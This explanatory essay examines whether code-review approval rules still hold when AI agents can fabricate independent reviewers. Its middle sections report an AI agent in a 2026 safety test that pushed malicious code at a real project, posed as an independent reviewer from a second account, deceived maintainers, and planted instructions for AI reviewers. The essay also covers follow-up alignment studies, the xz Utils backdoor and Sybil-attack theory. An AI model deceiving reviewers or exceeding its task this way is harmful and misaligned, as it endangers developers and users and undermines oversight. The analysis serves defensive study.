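# Can code review survive AI agents that fabricate independent reviewers?

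## What a second approval is supposed to guarantee

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Companies use it to catch mistakes and to spread knowledge of the code among their staff. Open-source projects, which publish their code and often take changes from strangers, also rely on it for security, because anyone trying to add harmful code has to get it past at least one other person. Many projects have their hosting platform block any change that lacks the required approval.

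The rule assumes that a second account belongs to a second person. That was never certain, and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own) make it less so. An agent can write a change and post a favourable review of it from another account, as one did in July 2026 for a malicious change. How much of the rule is still useful depends on what a second approval gives a project.

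### From pull request to merge

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the successive versions of every file. Most repositories have a main branch, the line of versions from which the project builds its releases. To change the program, a contributor copies that branch, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to review before it joins the main branch. The platform shows the old and new files side by side, and automated tests usually run. Other people comment or ask for changes, and the contributor pushes (uploads) new versions in reply. A maintainer, someone with the authority to merge changes, then merges the pull request or rejects it. After a merge, everyone who builds the software from the main branch gets the new code.

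Little of this is compulsory by default. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, an administrator has to turn the rules on. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that requires a specific number of approving reviews before anyone can merge. Those reviews must come from people with write permission, meaning their accounts can change the repository, or from a designated code owner, someone the project has put in charge of particular files. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. The approval threshold, written k below, is the required number of approving reviews, usually one or two.

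A counted approval is an approval from an account that the project's rules allow to satisfy the merge requirement. On a public project, other people can generally review a pull request too, but their approvals don't count toward that requirement. A supportive comment or uncounted approval is an endorsement, which has no formal effect but may sway the maintainer who has to decide. An impostor can endorse a change with any account, but a counted approval requires an account to which somebody in the project has granted write permission.

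Several optional settings determine how much assurance a counted approval provides. If a reviewer approves a pull request on Monday and the author adds forty lines on Tuesday, Monday's approval still stands unless the project has chosen otherwise. GitHub can dismiss such approvals as stale whenever someone modifies the proposed change, and its documentation recommends this for projects worried about someone "hijacking" an approved pull request. A milder setting requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last pushed to it. This also stops a maintainer from adding code to a stranger's pull request and then supplying the only approval. Administrators are exempt from all these restrictions unless the project extends the rules to them.

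A project can also require pull requests but no reviews. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) introduced that option for teams that wanted pull requests for tracking or automated testing but did not want merges to wait for approval. A history of merged pull requests is therefore no evidence that a second person read any of them.

### What the SLSA standard demands

The *Source* requirements of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) set a stricter rule. SLSA is a published standard that lets software producers show, and users check, how a given version was produced. It grades the handling of source code in four levels. The first requires using a version control system, and Source Level 4 adds two-party review, which means two or more trusted persons must agree to every change in a protected branch before it goes in. Level 4 is for organisations that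 want strong guarantees against "unilateral changes that would subvert their intent".

The SLSA rule requires two different trusted persons, who can be the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. The author can therefore be one of the two, provided the organisation already trusts the author. With k = 1 on GitHub, a project meets this rule when one maintainer writes a change and another approves it. GitHub's count differs from SLSA's when a stranger writes the change, because one maintainer's approval then satisfies GitHub's setting, but SLSA requires approval from a second trusted person.

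The definitions matter even more once agents are involved. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An untrusted person may propose and review changes but not approve them, so a favourable review from one counts as an endorsement. SLSA defines a trusted robot separately, as automation that the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no one can influence unilaterally. An organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from two-party review. The standard's examples are modest: bots that move code between repositories, and Dependabot, which updates the outside components a project uses.

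An AI agent therefore cannot supply either of the two agreements, however good its reviews are. If a maintainer uploads agent-written code under their own name, the maintainer counts as the uploader, and only one other trusted human has to review it. If the agent uploads the code through its own account, two humans have to review it, unless the organisation classes the agent as a trusted robot. That classification would stretch the definition of a trusted robot badly, since one person's prompt can determine what a coding agent writes even when nobody can tamper with the agent's own code.

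The standard also requires reviewers to have seen the final revision, so edits made during the review need review as well. An approval for one branch of one repository does not carry over to another, and the platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. These are all requirements, but the standard only recommends ("should" rather than "must") that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code.

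SLSA defines reviewers' identity more firmly than it tests it. The platform must have a way to identify and authenticate its actors, and must document how it identifies them. Authentication shows that whoever logs in holds the right credentials for that account, but not that two accounts have different owners. An early draft of SLSA set a stricter requirement, authentication that "maps back to a specific person", and gave a hardware security key as an example, but one person can own two keys. In practice, when the organisation decides whom to trust, it vouches that its trusted persons are different people.

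### The argument for a second reviewer

Behind both sets of rules stands an argument that neither spells out. It needs four premises:

1. **Distinctness.** The approvers are different people, and none of them is the author under another name.
2. **Entitlement.** The project has given each of them the authority to approve.
3. **Independence.** Each forms a judgement of their own, so that one may catch what another misses.
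4. **Examination.** Each examines the change and answers for having approved it.

If all four hold, a bad change gets in only when several people, each with a reason to look carefully, all fail to stop it.

The rules cover these premises very unevenly. Entitlement is the easiest to enforce because the platform can look up write permission in a database. For distinctness, GitHub compares accounts, while SLSA requires different humans and relies on the organisation to know that they are different. There is no setting for independence. Two honest maintainers may have learned the same habits and overlook the same flaws, and no permission system addresses such correlated errors. As for examination, the platform can record that someone clicked a button, and when, but not how carefully they read the code.

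The last premise also assumes that approvers face consequences. Someone who approves a harmful change may lose standing in the project, or a job, which is one reason to read carefully. These consequences have to reach a principal, the person or organisation that controls an account or agent and answers for what it does. If nobody can find the principal, there are no consequences for approving a harmful change.

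Several of the premises can fail together. When one actor controls both the author's account and the reviewer's, the reviewer is not distinct, independent or honestly examining the change, because the actor decided to approve it before the review began. Entitlement may still hold, since the second account may have genuine write permission. Independence and honest examination can also fail when the accounts belong to two real people, both entitled to approve, as commonly happens in busy offices where one person approves whatever the other sends. A project therefore needs its two approvers to be different humans, but proving that they are would not be enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

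### What a fabricated reviewer does to the odds

Suppose that each reviewer has probability m of missing a bad change and approving it, that reviewers' misses are independent, and that any one reviewer's objection stops the change. A bad change then gets in only if all k reviewers miss it, which happens with probability m^k. If m = 0.2, one reviewer lets through 20% of bad changes, two let through 4%, and three let through 0.8%.

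A fabricated reviewer is an identity controlled by whoever wrote the change it approves. It always approves, so its factor in the product is 1 instead of m. If s of the k reviewers are fabricated, the probability becomes m^(k−s).

| Approvals required (k) | None fabricated | One fabricated | Two fabricated | Three fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 100% | – |
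| 3 | 0.8% | 4% | 20% | 100% |

With three required approvals, two fabricated ones raise the risk of letting a bad change through from 0.8% to 20%, a factor of 25. The risk rises by a factor of (1/m)^s, where m is the chance that a genuine reviewer misses a bad change and s is the number of fabricated approvals. Fabrication therefore multiplies the risk more when the genuine reviewers are better. If each reviewer missed only one bad change in 20, three of them would let through about one in 8,000. With two of the three approvals fabricated, one in 20 would get through, which is 400 times as many.

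Many projects are in the top row of the table, where one fabricated approval that counts toward the requirement removes the whole safeguard. Raising k helps only if the attacker cannot raise s to match. Requiring five approvals instead of three adds no protection against an attacker who can fabricate four reviewers instead of two, because k − s is still 1.

Endorsements add nothing to s, but they may raise m for the genuine reviewers, who see that others are already satisfied. If a few favourable comments raised m from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented figures), the risk with two genuine reviewers would rise from 4% to 16% without any counted approvals from the attacker.

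Each premise of the argument corresponds to part of the formula. Entitlement determines which approvals count toward k, and distinctness is the claim that s is zero. Independence justifies the multiplication. Examination keeps m below 1, because a maintainer who approves without reading has an m of exactly 1 and protects the project no better than a fabricated reviewer.

The model is crude. The value of 0.2 is an example, not a measurement, and a deliberately disguised change is surely harder to catch than an honest bug. Correlated errors typically push the true risk above m^k. One objection also doesn't always stop a change. On GitHub, a reviewer's request for changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the request unless the project has limited who can do so. An account with write permission can therefore remove an objection as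 well as add an approval, which is a reason to limit who can dismiss reviews.

### How much of the work humans still do

The calculation assumes that reviewers have time to read the code, and the figures for 2026 make that harder to assume. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI now generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Google says human developers then review it. Meta and Microsoft were moving the same way. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites internal Meta documents from late 2025 that set a target of 55% agent-assisted code changes in certain groups. It also reports that Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's and Microsoft's are reported shares of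 code, while Meta's is a target for the share of code changes.

Agents now review code as well as write it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a 2026 guide for developers, reports that the company's own AI reviewer, Copilot, has done more than 60 million reviews, after growing tenfold in less than a year. More than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent. One developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, but humans can review only about as much as they could before. The guide also cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agent-written code brings more redundancy and technical debt (shortcuts that someone must fix later) than human-written code, yet reviewers feel better about approving it. If that holds widely, m is higher for agent-written changes just as they are becoming more common.

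The advice that follows is to spend about ten minutes on each pull request, including roughly three tracing the most important logic from input to output. Copilot should review first to catch mechanical errors, as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for the human. GitHub sells Copilot and so has an interest in recommending it, but the division of labour is sensible. It also makes the AI review an endorsement that is useful to the maintainer but can't replace a counted approval.

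OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. But agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and OpenAI still described humans as central to the work.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this as partial automation in which "humans remain involved". The figure measures how often humans help produce code, but not how often a different human, with no hand in the change, decides whether to accept it. The person who tells an agent what to build and corrects it along the way is the agent's principal, in the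 terms of the argument above, and so is on the author's side of the pull request. A change can count toward the 88% without any second person having looked at it, and a human may have carefully reviewed a change in the other 12% at the end.

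## Fabricated reviewers in practice

Someone can use a false identity to interfere with code review in three ways. If they control an account with write permission, they can submit an approval that counts. Without such an account, they can still post an endorsement and hope it sways a maintainer. If they are patient, they can do useful work under a false name until the project gives that account write permission, after which its approvals count too.

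These do different amounts of damage. In the formula m^(k−s), a fabricated counted approval raises s, while an endorsement can at most raise m, the genuine reviewers' chance of a miss. Earned standing changes neither at first but raises s later. Endorsements are by far the easiest to fabricate, since they need nobody's permission.

The person behind a false identity may invent a reviewer or impersonate a real one. Impersonating a known developer borrows that developer's reputation, but the real developer might find out and object. An invented reviewer avoids that risk but has no reputation to draw on. Strong login security makes it hard to take over a maintainer's account, but it doesn't stop someone from logging in normally to an account in an invented name. A lookalike account can display a maintainer's name, but it doesn't inherit the maintainer's permissions.

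### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, known as the flag. It tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

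That agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. According to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), it then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. The agent searched the site for the repository from which the machine might be downloading software. It chose one that belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test, and opened a pull request there containing malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software that the target installs.

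Using its first account as the change's author, the agent wrote that it had reviewed the change and thought it ready to merge. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under made-up names to press for approval. When someone outside the project warned on the pull request that it contained malware, the author account denied it. A second account, also controlled by the agent, posted that it had done its own review of the code and found no malware, and the author account thanked it for the "independent verification". Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces the exchange from AISI's technical report, along with a summary of the model's reasoning. According to that summary, the second account's comment was meant to look like independent feedback.

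No report of the incident mentions either account having write permission, so the second account's review was only an endorsement. It was aimed at the maintainer, who was weighing a public accusation and now saw an apparently uninvolved reader contradict it.

The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. A member of the public, perhaps the same person who posted the warning, suspected the change and ran it inside an isolated environment built for handling malicious code. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to the technical report, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm. After the warning, the agent called the malicious code an honest mistake, made a show of correcting it and tried to add it again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GitHub later helped AISI remove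 what the agent had left behind and confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

It is less certain whether the agent also impersonated anyone. The technology site tbreak reported that the agent based its fake accounts on real maintainers. AISI wrote only that the agent researched the maintainers and created multiple fake identities. The technical report describes the second account as posing as another human user, which fits an invented person better than a real one.

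The agent also left a message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. It made the message look like output from an automated tool. A maintainer could see from GitHub's record that no approval existed, but an agent that relied on the text of the discussion might not. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions and found that in five, the model had anticipated AI code review and tried to plant instructions to steer the reviewer.

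Agents also shared accounts during the incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used them. The number of accounts a project saw might therefore have been higher or lower than the number of agents behind them.

### What the test conditions allow one to conclude

AISI had designed the test to find out the most that the models could do. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, so the agents did not break out of any containment. AISI also never told them to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this instruction necessary for models trained to behave well.

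In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the intended route to the flag, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Constantin reports that this was true of the most serious case. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents in some runs took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed.

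The incident shows that an agent can invent a reviewer to support its own change, as a step towards some other goal, without anybody telling it to deceive. AISI wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Nobody at AISI wanted the pull request merged or knew at first that it existed, so a maintainer may face a fabricated reviewer even when the person running the agent is honest.

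The incident doesn't show how often agents fabricate reviewers in ordinary use. Nine of 43 runs, about one in five, involved unsanctioned actions, but that count includes everything from guessing passwords to uploading malware, and all the runs came from a single challenge with the filters off. AISI has begun to search about 40,000 past evaluation samples for similar behaviour, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. That search may give a better idea of how common the behaviour is in tests, but not on real projects.

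The agent also did not defeat a formal approval rule. It needed a maintainer's agreement and never got it. AISI still considers several of the cases close calls, because the outcomes depended on alert humans and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. That seems right for this case, since the maintainer was helped by a public warning from a stranger who happened to look. Many small projects don't have outsiders checking them.

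### The follow-up analyses of October 2026

On 23 October AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model behaved this way. They had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but worked independently and used different methods. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model failed to act as its developers intended.

In AISI's technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) began by replaying the incident. A long agent run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and removed wording that wrongly described the maintainers as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications,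 for instance that the accounts belonged to real people and lay outside the exercise. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of whatever the model did next.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. Adding a section headed with an explicit order not to attack reduced this to 3 in 25. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Most of the other models showed the same gap between answers and conduct to a lesser degree. Across ten models, the attack was continued or prepared for in 42% of 2,250 replays.

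Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. One of its most common reasons was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took to mean that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured a conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finished tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

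Asking an agent whether its reviewer is a separate person, or whether its plan would hurt anyone, seems insufficient as a remedy, because Mythos 5 could often answer such questions correctly and then go on as before.

A second experiment tested whether the incident was a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a clearly specified target, and recorded how far each model went towards attacking a third party. The stages included creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, and ended with an attempt to deliver malicious code.

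| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
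| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a human reviewer in 6%. These two rates were closer together for the other models. The limit on how much text the model could process cut most of Opus 4.8's runs short, so its figures may be too low.

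Both organisations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, whereas the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Because good conduct and suspicion of a test rose together, the experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may be partly true. AISI's caution is the safer guide for a project that receives changes from strangers. Opus 5.5's record of no attacks in 300 runs is encouraging about its behaviour in tests, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave on a real repository with no reason to suspect that anyone is watching.

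A different suspicion may have raised some figures. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the simulator was fabricating its results, and a model may be more likely to attack if it treats its environment as fake. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that, in pre-release tests, the model took such actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Even in a simulation, the attacks went beyond the model's assigned task. Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated while attacking them, so a model's statement that a target is fake is poor evidence that it is.

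### The slower route in xz Utils

Whoever attacked xz Utils took more than two years and got much further than the agent at AISI, which tried to get a malicious change accepted within a day or two. Xz Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, and one unpaid volunteer had done most of the work on it for years. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

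A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches in late 2021. In the spring of 2022, accounts unknown to the project's members began complaining on its mailing list about slow progress and calling for another maintainer. The existing maintainer replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a larger role. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.

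Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that could have let the attacker run commands on affected machines. Unknown accounts appeared again, this time urging Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the newer release, and Debian's development version did. Days later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on his test machine had become slow and found the backdoor. The releases had not yet reached most of the stable systems that people rely on.

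Nobody has publicly established who was behind the contributor, or proved that the same actor ran the accounts that applied the pressure. If the same actor ran both, the case combines two uses of a false identity. First, the complaining accounts endorsed a person, whereas the agent's second account in 2026 endorsed a change. Second, the contributor earned standing and received genuine permission from the project, even if the name was false.

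A required second approval would have helped only partly. With k = 1, an attacker with write permission can submit a change from an outside account and approve it as a maintainer. SLSA's rule of two trusted persons would prevent this, because the honest maintainer would still have to agree. However, some of the malicious code appeared only in the release packages the contributor prepared, and a rule about pull requests doesn't cover what someone adds to a package afterwards.

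An agent can pressure a maintainer without using false accounts. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, to make him reverse his rejection of its pull request. The agent used one identity and no invented supporters, so proof that every commenter was a different person would not have protected him.

### Whether endorsements work

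The xz Utils maintainer shared control after the pressure campaign, but he might have done so without a single complaint, because he was overworked and the contributor had by then been useful to him. In the AISI incident the endorsement failed, but this is only one observation, and the conditions were unfavourable because someone had already posted a correct accusation of malware on the same page. We can learn little from either case about how much a favourable comment sways a reviewer, and experiments are more useful for that.

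The best-known example comes from outside software. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a website where users post and rate comments about the news. Over five months, they randomly gave about 4,000 of roughly 101,000 new comments a single fake upvote and about 2,000 a single fake downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. The advantage lasted, and the comments with a fake upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

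Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They prompted some further downvotes, but other users added enough upvotes to offset them. If maintainers likewise correct undeserved criticism but not undeserved praise, a false endorsement is more likely to survive than a false objection, which is worse for security than the reverse.

There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect in code review. Upvoting takes a second and voters aren't accountable for it, while a maintainer who merges malware has to deal with the consequences. A reader can also check whether code downloads something it shouldn't, whereas judging if a news comment deserves praise is partly a matter of taste. The effect also varied by subject, and the researchers detected none for comments on information technology.

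The evidence from programmers is mixed. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers review code, some of whom could see an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. When the comment concerned a kind of bug that reviewers usually overlook, those who saw it were more likely to find another of the same kind, and they were no worse at finding other kinds. But the comments all described real bugs, and the experiment did not include a reviewer falsely declaring the code clean.

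*The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to a false endorsement. Programmers saw pieces of code, each with a made-up score for how easy it was to understand. Those who saw a better score rated the code as considerably easier to understand, but their speed and accuracy in answering questions about it did not noticeably change. By analogy, a false endorsement might have little effect on a maintainer who works through the change line by line, but a large effect on one who is deciding from a general impression whether it needs that much attention.

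Suppose that a false endorsement made reviewers 32% more likely to miss a bad change. This figure comes from the news site and may well be too high for code. A reviewer who had missed 20% of bad changes would then miss about 26%, and two such reviewers together would let through 7% instead of 4%. A fabricated approval that counted as one of two required approvals would do more harm, raising that share from 4% to 20%. A project that denies the attacker write permission has therefore prevented most of the damage, provided its maintainers still read the code when a stranger tells them it is fine.

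## The Sybil attack and Douceur's impossibility result

Refusing write permission to strangers works only as long as a project can manage without their approvals. If its maintainers are overworked and capable outsiders offer to review, the project could count approvals from any account that passes an entry test. It would then need to know whether two accounts that passed belong to different people.

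In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft researcher John Douceur argued that it is practically impossible to ensure that separate identities in a large open system belong to separate parties unless a central authority vouches for who is who. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personality disorder. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such networks guard against a dishonest computer by giving the same job to several computers, much as a project requires k approvals. The precaution fails if those computers are really one computer using several identities.

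### Entities and identities

Douceur distinguishes entities from identities. An entity is an actor, in his case a computer on the network. An identity is a name that an entity uses across multiple messages. It can be based on a cryptographic key, so nobody else can send messages under the same name. Most earlier research on electronic identity focused on making identities lasting and hard to forge, but those properties don't show whether two identities belong to the same entity.

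In code review, the identities are accounts and the entity is whoever controls them. An agent with two accounts is one entity, and so are fifty copies of an agent working for the same principal.

The entities in Douceur's model communicate only by broadcasting messages. Every message reaches all entities within a fixed time, but the network doesn't record who sent it. Honest entities (the set C) follow the rules and present one identity each, while dishonest entities (the set F) may do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. An honest entity must decide which identities to accept, ideally accepting all the genuine ones and no counterfeits.

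Douceur's model is easier to defend than the internet, since messages never get lost and nobody can jam the network. That strengthens the result, because an attack that works in the model will also work under worse conditions. Douceur did exclude direct cables between entities, since a cable would already identify whoever was at the other end.

Without an authority to ask, the deciding entity can test identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others. Two of Douceur's four lemmas (small theorems) deal with testing and two with vouching.

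### Testing accounts directly

Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something neither could do alone. A test therefore has to use up a resource that each participant has in limited supply.

Lemma 1 shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass such a test under ⌊ρ⌋ identities, where ⌊ρ⌋ is ρ rounded down to a whole number. This is because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass.

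Suppose a project requires each would-be reviewer to write a sound review of a sample change within one evening, and its least available volunteer can only just manage this. Anyone who can do 4.5 times as much in an evening (ρ = 4.5) can enrol four accounts. At k = 2, they need only two of these to approve a change, plus any other account to submit it. A longer test would reduce ρ only by shutting out the slower honest reviewers.

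Douceur describes three tests that could in theory limit an attacker to ⌊ρ⌋ identities. The first calls for identities and accepts only replies that arrive within a short interval, which exploits the limits of the attacker's connection. The second gives each identity a large amount of unique data to store and later asks for excerpts. The third requires each identity to solve a puzzle by finding an input that contains a given random number and whose hash, a scrambled digest of fixed length, ends in n zero bits. The puzzle can only be solved by trial and error, so each extra zero doubles the expected work. With n = 20, finding a solution takes about a million attempts, while checking it takes a single hash.

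All three assume that an attacker can't reuse the resources spent on one identity to create another, but many everyday tests allow this. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which one resource, such as a phone number, can support several accounts. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates that assumed a separate charge for every account overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

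The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise, by Lemma 2, there is no limit on the number of identities an attacker can create, even with no more resources than the weakest honest participant. The attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same resources to pass it under another. If the project in the example tests applicants whenever they apply, someone with one free evening a week can enrol 52 accounts in a year.

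Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and drop any identity that fails to produce them. But that data has to fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little room for real work. The equivalent for code review would be for all reviewers to retake the entry test together on the same evening, repeatedly, for as long as they wanted their approvals to count.

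The same research group generalized this in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026), which compares the resources needed to maintain the influence of s participants over T periods. If an attacker can buy a resource once, reuse it and move it between identities, as with money or computer hardware, the amount needed grows with s but hardly with T. If every identity needs fresh effort in every period, the amount grows with s × T. Ignoring coordination, ten accounts maintained for 52 weeks then require 520 units instead of ten. Real-time human participation belongs to the second kind, provided that people can't outsource or automate it.

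Honest participants also have to spend resources on such tests. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out a long-standing argument that they end up spending more than the value of what they are protecting, because attackers can save their resources for a single occasion while honest participants have to spend a comparable amount every time. Bitcoin depends on a test of this kind and has survived, but it rewards participants for their computing. According to Maleki and colleagues, newer schemes let honest participants spend far less than the attacker during a serious attack. That weakens the argument, although unpaid reviewers would still have to do some extra work just to prove that they exist.

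### Letting accepted accounts vouch for others

Participants could share the work by relying on one another's tests. Lemmas 3 and 4 concern a rule that accepts an identity once q previously accepted identities have vouched for it.

Under Lemma 3, a set of attackers F can present any number of identities if it has at least q members, or if its combined resources equal those of q + |F| of the weakest honest participants, where |F| is the number of attackers. Either way, the attackers can get q identities accepted by passing tests, and those q can vouch for anybody. The extra |F| is needed because each attacker may have some resources left over that aren't enough to pass another test. For example, if three attackers each have 1.9 times the minimum, they have 5.7 times the minimum in total but can pass only three tests, because none of them can use the leftover 0.9.

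With q = 2, two colluding reviewers can vouch for any number of fake ones, and so can one reviewer who passes the entry test twice. Raising q makes it harder to get the first q accounts accepted, but doesn't limit how many more those accounts can then vouch for.

Lemma 4 shows that if honest participants run their tests at times of their own choosing, an attacker working alone with minimal resources can present ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities. In a project with 100 honest reviewers where two must vouch for each applicant (q = 2), the attacker can divide the reviewers into 50 pairs and take the test once with each pair under a different name. Each pair truthfully vouches for the one applicant it tested, so the attacker ends up with 50 accounts.

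Douceur's lemma alone gives the attacker only 50 accounts, but combining it with the previous lemma gives more. Once the attacker has q accepted accounts, those accounts can vouch for others. With 100 honest reviewers, the attacker can reach q accounts for any q up to 10.

| Vouchers required (q) | Accounts one weak attacker can get from 100 uncoordinated reviewers | Enough to vouch for more? |
|---|---|---|
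| 2 | 50 | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 11 | 9 | No |
| 34 | 2 | No |
| 51 | 1 | No |

The attacker is limited to a single account only at q = 51, when every newcomer has to convince a majority of the existing reviewers, and few projects could ask volunteers to do that.

Alternatively, all the honest participants can test at the same time. Whether an applicant can cope with 100 simultaneous tests depends on the resource being tested. Storage tests probably fail, since space that holds one tester's data can't hold another's. Hash puzzles work better, because an applicant can merge them and answer every tester with one solution. A tester can also compare solutions to catch an applicant who uses the same one for several identities. In code review, the equivalent would be a single sample review that all 100 reviewers assess on the same day. A project that organised this would in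 effect be running a central entry test.

### What agents change

The lemmas hold for any technology, but their inputs have changed. Among human reviewers ρ was modest, because few people can do the work of five others in the same time. An agent can run as many copies at once as its principal will pay for, so ρ becomes roughly a ratio of budgets. Honest reviewers can also use agents, but ρ depends on the weakest participant the project wants to admit, who may be a volunteer with no budget.

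AI agents weaken simultaneous tests the most. These tests were the answer to Lemma 2 because a person can give full attention to only one test at a time. Fifty copies of an agent can take fifty tests at once. Lemma 4 changes least, since its attacker already needed only the minimum resources. Agents can also pool their accounts, as some did in the July 2026 incident.

Without an entry test, the number of accounts says little about how many people are behind them. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents each. One of its researchers told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million in minutes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives new accounts little weight until they have earned a reputation, but describes this wait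 as a weak barrier to a patient attacker who can start thousands of accounts.

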